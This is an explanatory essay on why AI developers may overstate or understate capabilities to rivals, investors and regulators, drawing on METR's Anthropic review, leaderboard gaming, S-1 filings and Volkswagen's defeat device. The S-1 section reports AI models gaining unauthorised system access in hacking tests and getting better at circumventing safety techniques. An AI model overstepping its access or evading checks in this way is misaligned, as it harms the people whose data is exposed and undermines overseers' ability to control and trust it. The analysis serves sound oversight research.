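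Concern for reputation can discourage bluffing. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) models announcements that cost nothing to make but are partly informative because firms care about their reputations. Penalties have a similar effect. Gill describes a 2001 study by Bayus, Jain and Rao in which a company could face antitrust penalties for missing an announced launch date. Announcing an early date can then deter a rival, because a company with low development costs is more likely to meet it.

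Bayus, Jain and Rao also collected data on 123 important software products that companies announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60 per cent came out at least six months after they were announced, and 47 per cent came out more than three months late. These figures don't show how many announcements were bluffs, because software projects often run late by accident.

A bluff works best when some firms really could do what the bluffer describes, when rivals can't check the claim in time, and when the bluffer has little reputation to lose. Bluffing about an internal model that the company never plans to release is much safer than bluffing about a forthcoming public model, which competitors can test within hours of its release.

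### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other laboratories' models.

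METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public can't check most of the report's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

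Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a competitor would want to copy the details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research. But outsiders can't tell whether the redactions also removed something embarrassing, and they have only METR's word that the redactions didn't distort the findings. The redactions also didn't hide Anthropic's pace, which alone is enough to make a close rival speed up. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but not the method that would help a rival do the same.

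METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic described the speed-up that its research got from AI as significant but still less than twofold. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

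The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, and nobody has shown that it was false. The dispute is about its presentation, which leaves readers with an impression of slower progress than the private report gave. Anthropic may have wanted to hide its progress from rivals or stay below one of its own safety thresholds, or it may simply have been cautious about an uncertain number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

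### The published loss curves

On 22 November, two and a half weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a kind of data that laboratories usually keep secret. A lower loss means that a model predicts text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

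Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. It includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 points out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last scores well above Anthropic's best public model on the company's capability index. OpenAI's curve also includes an unreleased model.

Anthropic's decision to publish this is compatible with the redactions a month earlier, because a loss curve shows rivals how fast a company is improving but not how, so it helps them little. Pachocki also had a purpose that the race models leave out. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Competitors can't easily hold each other to such limits without some information about each other's progress.

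A company could also use a curve like this to bluff, although there is no evidence that either company has. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki himself named the difficulty of comparing laboratories as a weakness of the proposal. The two curves therefore show each company's trend much better than they show which company is ahead.

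If developers adopted a limit, they would have a reason to make their models' loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers can game the measure, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high, even though it could do almost everything other models can.

### DeepSeek's training cost

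The best-known dispute over a published figure concerns the cost of DeepSeek-V3. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many readers took this as the price of catching up with the leading American labs. Critics answered that DeepSeek must have spent far more. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for example, estimated that the company had invested over $500 million in chips.

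The two figures measure different things and could both be right. DeepSeek's covers the training of one model, and the company stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The chip estimate covers equipment that the company can use for many models. DeepSeek's figure is also consistent with the model's size. Dividing the 3.3 × 10^24 operations needed to train the model by the reported chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of its rated speed, which is ordinary for training.

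Nobody has shown that DeepSeek's figure is false, but the choice of what to count made the company look remarkably efficient. So did the omission, described earlier, of the stronger model that helped to train V3. Unlike a claimed lead, a low reported cost may encourage distant competitors to enter the race by making it look cheap to catch up. A competitor that relied on DeepSeek's figure and budgeted 6 million dollars would soon run out of money.

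### What confidential filing changes

A developer can avoid helping its rivals by reporting to an authority in confidence. If publishing a result would cost it 50 million dollars in lost advantage, a confidential filing with a 2 per cent chance of leaking has an expected cost of 1 million. Confidentiality also removes the reason to bluff rivals in the filing, since they will not see it.

Confidential reporting doesn't remove the reasons to hide things from the authority that receives the reports. A developer that would have to delay a launch if it reported a dangerous capability gains as much from omitting it from a confidential report as from a public one. Some developers may also regard the authority as part of the competition. The racers in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues are states. A Chinese company reporting to an American agency, or the reverse, might distrust a promise of secrecy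 and fear that its information would reach the other country's laboratories or armed forces.

Developers can also keep exaggerating in public. An authority with a confidential report can compare it with the company's public claims, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's risk report. For the previous risk report, in February, Anthropic had also given METR an internal review, some results of its monitoring for signs of faster research, and details of its staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But the authority can correct the public record only if it may publish what it finds. An official bound to complete secrecy could find a false public claim and be unable to warn anyone. METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted evidence.

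Secrecy also prevents competitors from checking reports, though they are among the few people with the experience to notice an implausible cost or training time. An authority that keeps reports from competitors needs its own experts to check the figures.

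## What investors are told and what regulators are told

Frontier models cost more to build than most developers earn, so developers depend on investors, who pay more for a company whose models look strong. This gives a developer a reason to overstate its models' capabilities to investors, while safety laws give it a reason to understate them to regulators. The developer has to weigh these reasons against each other if investors and regulators hear the same statement, but not if it can speak to each in private.

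### Why investors reward exaggeration

Suppose a start-up would be worth 100 million dollars if investors knew the truth about its model, and 300 million if they believed the model was the best in its field. Selling a fifth of its shares would raise 20 million if it described the model honestly, or 60 million if it exaggerated. The founders could spend the extra 40 million on compute and staff, which might make the claim true before anyone checks it. They may therefore see the claim as premature rather than false, but legally its truth depends on the facts on the day the company made it.

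Honest companies also suffer when others exaggerate, because they look worse than they are. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of competition. In the simulation, funders give capital to providers with high benchmark scores, and each provider's published score is its best result so far, so it never falls. These are assumptions of the model, not findings about real investors, but they describe a plausible loop in which a high score brings in money that pays for work on the next high score.

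Investors can protect themselves by asking for a demonstration, but this defence fails if they can't see who or what is doing the work.

### Three cases of AI washing

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, announced two settlements over AI washing in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' own data, such as their spending and social media activity, to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never done this. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim. The other company, Global Predictions, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found these claims false or misleading too.

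Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. These penalties are too small to meet the honesty condition, under which the expected penalty must exceed the gain from lying, unless the gain is also small. If a firm has a one in five chance of being caught, a $225,000 penalty deters only lies worth less than $45,000, apart from any damage to its reputation.

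The case of Nate, a shopping app, is more serious. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app's AI could complete purchases on any shopping site without human help. Federal prosecutors say that the AI completed effectively none of the purchases and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. Nate ran out of money in early 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. The claims against Saniger are allegations, whereas the SEC's findings on the two advisers are part of settled orders.

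An investor who tried Nate's app would have seen the purchase go through, but couldn't have told from that whether a machine or a person had made it. Prosecutors also allege that Saniger restricted his employees' access to the automation figures, so the people best placed to expose a false claim about automation couldn't easily check it.

In all three cases, the AI that the company described did not exist or did not do the job. A leading developer is unlikely to need such a lie, because it has a powerful model. It is tempted instead to make the model look a little better than its competitors' models.

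### Picking the best score

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Arena then fits a statistical model to the votes, in which each AI model j has a quality R_j and

chance that users prefer model 1 to model 2 = e^(R_1) ÷ (e^(R_1) + e^(R_2)).

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that investors, customers and developers all treat the ranking as a credible sign of quality. They also note that users at the time preferred the top model to the one in twentieth place only 58 per cent of the time, so a little luck with the votes could move a model several places.

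*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), written partly by researchers at the developer Cohere, examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena had let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena disputed the paper's conclusions, and Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticised, but the private testing was not in doubt.

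Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and luck moves each score up or down by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-scoring one will score about 20 points above its true level on average. If Arena collects fresh votes after the public release, as Hays and colleagues recommend, the advantage from luck disappears and only the advantage from real differences between versions remains.

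In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental" version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, ranked second on Arena. The public version later ranked about thirty places lower. The announcement was accurate, since Meta had labelled the tested version as experimental, but a hurried reader would have assumed the score was for the released product.

Hays and colleagues study a simpler trick, in which a company openly enters several copies of the same model. Each copy gets its own random votes, and the company can advertise whichever does best. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, it has 5 of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36 per cent. An extra copy also changes the competition for every other model, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many votes. Their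 main theorem shows that, with enough models and votes, a company with a realistic but uncertain chance of winning gains by adding a copy.

To measure the effect of adding copies of a model, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as each model's true quality and simulated new votes with one to five added copies. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had met 30 times or fewer. These simulations show what a company could gain, not that any company has done this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a real trial in which one of two identical copies ranked several places above the other. Hays and colleagues add that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, which the ranking does not show.

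Under the proposed remedy, each company ranks its own models before the votes come in, and no model can score higher than one its maker ranked above it. A company that enters two copies of a model gains almost nothing from the second, because it must rank them without knowing which will score higher by chance. A company may still misrank its models. For example, it may rank an open model that could win its own category above a better closed model, so that a bad result for the closed model can't lower the open model's score.

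The same approach would help with company announcements. A developer that had to name its test, model version and number of attempts in advance couldn't pick the most flattering combination afterwards.

### One statement, two audiences

The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 how a second audience can change what a speaker says to the first. They studied cheap talk, which is statements that speakers can make freely and nobody can verify. A listener should believe such a statement only if the speaker would not gain by lying. When two audiences hear the same statement, its credibility depends on the speaker's total gain from lying to both.

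Suppose a developer's model is either strong or weak, and only the developer knows which. A regulator requires any developer it believes to be strong to adopt safeguards costing $60 million. Investors pay more for a developer they believe to be strong, but a weak one gains less from this belief because customers soon find out and the share price falls. The table shows how much each kind of developer gains, in millions of dollars, if the regulator and investors both believe it is strong rather than weak.

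| True model | Gain from investors | Cost from the regulator | Total | Best public claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 60 | +40 | Strong |
| Weak | 40 | 60 | −20 | Weak |

Both developers tell the truth in public. In private, both would tell investors that their model is strong and the regulator that it is weak, so each would lie to one of the two audiences. Sensible listeners would learn nothing, because they would realise that both developers were saying the same thing. Farrell and Gibbons call the effect of the public statement mutual discipline, because each audience keeps the speaker honest with the other.

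Both developers report truthfully only if safeguards cost more than the weak developer would gain from investors by claiming to be strong, but less than the strong developer would gain. If safeguards cost 30 million, both claim to be strong, and if they cost 120 million, both claim to be weak. A regulator rarely knows these gains, which change with the stock market, so it can't count on setting the cost between them.

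A second audience can also make a developer less honest. Suppose a developer would gain 10 million dollars by telling the regulator about a failed safeguard, because the regulator would help to fix it, but would lose 30 million if investors heard. It will then report the failure only if the report stays confidential. Confidential reporting therefore makes admissions easier, but it removes the pressure to be honest that comes from having to tell everyone the same thing.

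Robert Gertner, Gibbons and David Scharfstein analysed a similar problem in 1988. In their model, a competitor can see the terms on which a firm raises money, and those terms reveal something about the firm's prospects. Investors pay the right price on average whether or not firms reveal their prospects, because strong firms lose what weak firms gain by hiding theirs. So the competitor's reaction determines whether firms reveal their prospects.

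The same reasoning gives a rough prediction of what happens when a regulator takes the competitor's place. Suppose half of all developers are strong and safeguards cost 60 million dollars per developer. If every developer reveals its type, only the strong ones need safeguards, so the average cost is 30 million. If none does and the regulator imposes safeguards on all, the average is 60 million, so developers do better by revealing their types. If the regulator requires no safeguards in doubtful cases, the cost is zero and developers do better by staying vague. The analogy is loose because firms in the original model signal through financial contracts rather than statements, but it suggests that lenient treatment of doubtful cases also encourages developers to be vague with investors.

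### When the two pressures cancel out

Capability has many levels, so a developer can slightly overstate or understate it. Tracy Lewis and David Sappington gave the standard treatment of such choices in 1989, using the term countervailing incentives. A regulated company normally overstates its running costs to justify higher prices. But if companies with high running costs have low fixed costs, and the regulator also pays for fixed costs, a company that overstates its running costs has to accept less for its fixed costs. Lewis and Sappington showed that a regulator can sometimes do better by creating opposing incentives of this kind.

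Suppose a developer's capability is x on a scale from 0 to 10, and it reports r. Investors add 10 million dollars to its value for each point it reports. The regulator's safeguards cost r² million, so they become expensive quickly at the top of the scale. The expected penalty for misreporting is 4 × (r − x)² million. If one public report goes to both audiences, the developer chooses r to maximise

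10r − r² − 4(r − x)²,

which gives r = 1 + 0.8x. If it can report to each in private, and faces the same penalty for each report, it tells investors x + 1.25 and the regulator 0.8x.

| True capability | Private report to investors | Private report to the regulator | One public report to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 9.25 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

The public report is closer to the truth than either private one in every row of the table. The two pressures cancel out exactly only for a developer whose true capability is 5. A weaker developer still exaggerates, because at its level the investors' reward for reporting another point is larger than the added cost of safeguards, and a stronger one still understates. Without a penalty for misreporting, every developer would report 5 whatever its true capability, and the report would be useless. Opposing incentives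 therefore make a penalty more effective but can't replace it.

A reader who knew what penalty a company expects and how much a higher score is worth to it could work out from its report how capable its AI really is. In practice, investors and officials don't know these things.

A prospectus is public, so a safety regulator can read what a developer tells investors and check the developer's safety filing against it, though only where the two cover the same facts. Investors can't make the same comparison, because California keeps confidential the summaries of internal risk that developers send it.

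### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, with the SEC. The statement contains the prospectus, which describes the company to buyers. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. According to its announcement that day (Anthropic 2026), the statement had not yet taken effect and the company had not set a price or a number of shares.

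SEC staff review registration statements but do not certify them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The company and its advisers remain responsible for the accuracy of the prospectus.

Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was 41 million dollars in 2023, 4.6 billion in 2025 and 16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Whether that half-year shows a profit or a loss depends on the measure used. Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) quotes press reports of a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars, an operating loss of 693 million and an adjusted operating profit of 1.6 billion, all from the same accounts. Most of the net loss is an accounting adjustment, which grew because the company's value had risen.

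Anthropic's October filing omitted third-quarter revenue, and some critics accused the company of hiding the figures because growth had slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued instead that 26 days was too little time to prepare figures to the required standard and that they would probably appear in the next amendment. They appeared a week later. Tsai quotes CNBC's figure of roughly 17 billion dollars, about 47 per cent more than in the second quarter. Revenue had more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so growth had slowed. But Anthropic corrected the omission within a week, before it had sold any shares, so the omission is poor evidence that the company intended to deceive.

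Anthropic told investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

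In the filing's most quoted sentence, as transcribed by ABC News, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This careful wording reports that others have concerns, makes the danger conditional on missing safeguards and gives no probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

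Other passages are more specific. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in the filing that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that the company may notice a significant acceleration in its development only after it has happened.

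In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. This is consistent with the warning to investors, because the estimate applied to one date and the prospectus describes a limit on how soon the company would notice a change. But the warning, if taken seriously, is a reason to trust the estimate less.

The other apparent conflict is between the prospectus's discussion of existential danger and the risk report's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. These statements can also both be true, because the risk report was about the models Anthropic had in July and the prospectus is about more advanced systems that lack adequate safeguards. They would contradict each other only if they described the same systems under the same conditions. For example, if a developer told investors that a model had passed a hacking test, and told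 California that the same version had failed it with the same tools and budget, at least one statement would be false.

Anthropic has opposite incentives when it reports the speed of AI research to investors and to regulators. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors who accept the plan will value the company more highly if they see evidence of rapid acceleration. The same evidence would bring Anthropic closer to the warning threshold in its own safety rules. The two-audience model predicts that Anthropic will be tempted to stress acceleration to investors and minimise it in safety reports, but the model can't show that Anthropic has done so.

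### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, so its prospectus covers the Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, calls Grok "one of the world's most advanced frontier models". As evidence, SpaceX says that Grok reached "frontier-level performance in scientific reasoning" on one test, GPQA Diamond, within two years of its first release, and that this was faster than other leading providers had reported.

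The claim may well be accurate, but it is about how quickly xAI caught up on a test that SpaceX chose. An investor can't tell from it how Grok compares with its competitors at other tasks, or whether Grok was still level with them in June 2026. A company that starts later can also learn from its predecessors' published work, so a fast start is less impressive than it sounds.

The user figures need similar care. SpaceX reports about 1.3 billion accounts active over twelve months across Grok and the social network X, and about 550 million monthly users, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. According to the glossary, the total number of accounts "may include fake, spam or bot accounts if they are active". All of this is in the document, but a hurried reader may remember only the largest number.

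SpaceX's warnings to investors about AI include many matters that had already reached regulators or courts. They cover an Irish data protection inquiry, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots, and investigations into allegations that people used its AI to make sexual images without consent. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that the company also warns about Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that it lists the EU's AI Act and the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI as risks themselves, so investors know that the reporting duties could cost xAI money.

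SOC Investment Group, an investor group, asked why SpaceX's IPO filing did not report a test for impairment (a large unexpected fall in an asset's value), according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Leaving out the test is a breach only if accounting rules required one, so the omission was disputed but not proven to be a false statement.

Anthropic wrote far more about risk than SpaceX did. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic and 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Risk factors list what could harm a company's investors, so some of the difference reflects the business. SpaceX has rockets and satellites to write about, while Anthropic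 has only AI. The page counts are weak evidence of which company is more open about the dangers of its models.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all filed draft listing papers by June, but that people now expected OpenAI to list in 2027. SpaceX sold its shares in June. A company can file its draft confidentially, so until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders can't compare what it tells investors with what it has told regulators in California or Brussels.

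### Liability for a false prospectus

American law punishes false statements in a prospectus more reliably than false statements in most other company documents. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company is liable even if it was careful. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so they have reason to question the company's claims before the sale.

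Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $50 each, and the price falls to $30 when investors learn that it invented a benchmark result in its prospectus. Buyers who still hold their shares can claim up to $20 per share, or $2 billion in total, unless the company proves that something else caused the fall. California's SB 53, by contrast, excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A developer therefore risks more by making a false claim in its prospectus than by making it in its safety report.

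The protection has gaps. Investors recover money only if the share price falls, so a developer that hides a danger may pay nothing if the danger never becomes public. Courts also assume that no sensible investor relies on vague praise such as "world-leading". Opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact, although a company can be liable if it does not hold the opinion or leaves out facts that undermine its basis. A selective benchmark result is also hard to challenge because the score is true, but a court could find it misleading if the company concealed that it was the best of 27 attempts and investors would have cared.

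A 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful cautions, but it does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Courts also apply a similar doctrine of their own, under which a specific warning next to a forecast can defeat a claim that the forecast was misleading. A company that predicts rapid growth therefore has good reason to list what might prevent it.

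This is much of the reason risk sections are so long. Adding a risk takes a few sentences, while omitting one could cost the company a lot of money if it occurs. Suppose a company faces one danger with a 30 per cent chance and 99 others with a 1 per cent chance each. Its lawyers will list all 100, usually without probabilities, so the reader can't tell which one matters most. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* explains that these disclosures help shield companies from later liability and do not imply that every listed outcome is likely. The SEC recognises the problem and requires a summary of at most two pages when the risk section is longer than 15 pages.

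Risk factors have some value to investors. In accounting research published in 2014, John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks write more about them, and that investors respond to the information. The useful parts are usually the specific ones, such as an account of something that has already happened.

American courts encourage such specifics. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as something that might happen, when it already had. Anthropic avoids that problem by warning that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", in ABC News' transcription. Investors learn more from "have been" than from pages of possible disasters, though the wording may owe as much to Anthropic's lawyers as to its openness.

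### Candour or advertisement

Mills describes the filing as "an unusually candid warning", and there is a good case for this reading. Anthropic's founders set up the company largely because of these dangers and have talked about them for years, so the warnings weren't invented for the share sale. The warnings could also hurt Anthropic, because customers may hesitate to rely on a model that might escape its maker's control, and anyone who later sues the company over an accident can quote the prospectus to show that it knew the danger.

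The warnings can also work as advertising. A model that could help build a weapon must be very capable, and a company that worries about it sounds like a responsible supplier. Ortutay writes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point", and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Securities law does little to discourage this kind of boast, because it punishes statements that make shares look more valuable than they are, and an overly gloomy warning seldom leaves investors with a loss to sue over. A developer that wanted to exaggerate its model's power would therefore run less legal risk doing so in the section on dangers than in the section on products.

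A third explanation, besides candour and salesmanship, is that employees had already spoken publicly about the danger, and lawyers would find it hard to justify a prospectus that ignored their statements. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, an Anthropic researcher had resigned before the filing with a warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. The State of AI was about half right in predicting that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The filing does warn that an accident with any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, but it also mentions the danger to humanity directly.

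Some of the evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. Advertising should favour dangers that make the product look powerful, such as weapons capability. Advertising gives a company no reason to admit that its safeguards are incomplete, that it may become worse at measuring its models' behaviour, or that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic's filing admits all three. This is evidence against the filing being purely a sales pitch, though a cautious lawyer would also include these admissions.

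A company's actions are better evidence of whether it believes its warnings than the wording of those warnings. If Anthropic believes that capability may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills quotes the filing, it should sometimes delay a profitable release or limit its use until the measures are ready. A delay is informative only if the company gives up revenue by waiting, because a shortage of chips or a faulty product can also hold up a release. According to Mowshowitz, the filing treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. That could be a reasonable judgement about competition or a convenient excuse, but either way investors may never see Anthropic give up revenue for this reason.

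It would also help to compare what a company tells different audiences. A company that warns investors about catastrophic risk should describe the same dangers in more detail in its confidential reports to officials, and should not lobby against rules meant to address them. If it stresses danger only where that makes its product sound impressive, its warnings are much more likely to be advertising.

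## What emissions scandals show

No authority has publicly shown that an AI developer filed a false capability report, so the clearest evidence of how such reports go wrong comes from older industries. Evidence from air pollution is especially useful because researchers have compared what companies and officials reported with independent measurements.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

A manufacturer can't sell a car model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When Volkswagen applied for certificates for its diesels, it ran the tests itself and sent in the results with a signed statement. In the main test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published 31-minute speed schedule that covers 17.8 kilometres and never exceeds 91 kilometres an hour. Instruments measure pollutants in the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides (NOx),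 which contribute to smog.

Around 2006, Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where a much stricter NOx limit was about to apply. Supervisors realised that they couldn't meet the limit with a car that enough people would want to buy. According to the plea agreement the company later signed with the Justice Department, its employees instead designed software that recognised the speed schedule of the official emissions test. The car met the limit during tests, but on the road the software cut back the pollution controls, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit. American law calls such a feature a defeat device.

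Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA as saying that the software detected tests from signals including the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car being tested on rollers is easy to recognise because its wheels turn at speed while nobody steers.

The cheating made the cars easier to sell. The larger models cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and less frequent servicing. When some engineers objected in 2006, their supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

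According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), parts of some Volkswagen cars began to fail around 2012, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. Volkswagen installed the change in customers' cars as an update and misled regulators about its purpose.

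### The measurements on the road

European researchers had already found that diesel cars driven on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to test diesels in the United States, where limits were stricter. The contract was worth only about $69,000, according to slides by one of the university's researchers, Thiruvengadam (2019).

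For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove each on five Californian routes, covering a Los Angeles motorway, a mountain road, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and the press later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

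| Car | NOx on the five routes, compared with the limit | NOx in the laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | A little over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested in this laboratory |

The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but were below it when the car drove at a steady speed on flat stretches.

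Several details made an innocent explanation unlikely. The same two Volkswagens passed in the laboratory and polluted on the road, and the team checked its portable instruments against the laboratory's. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than the cold engine at the start of the official test. The route through central Los Angeles was almost the same as the one officials had used to develop the test schedule. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

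Even so, Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They warned against generalising from three cars and suggested a technical reason for some of the Jetta's emissions. In October, ICCT (2014) combined their data with European measurements in a study of 15 cars, 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres.

### From denial to admission

California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the results. Employees responded with test data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults, while the regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. At one point Volkswagen blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. The Justice Department says this stage lasted over 18 months, counting from March 2014, although the university's full report is dated 15 May.

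The regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's diesels for the 2016 model year until the company gave an adequate explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and to pay billions of dollars in penalties. It had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States.

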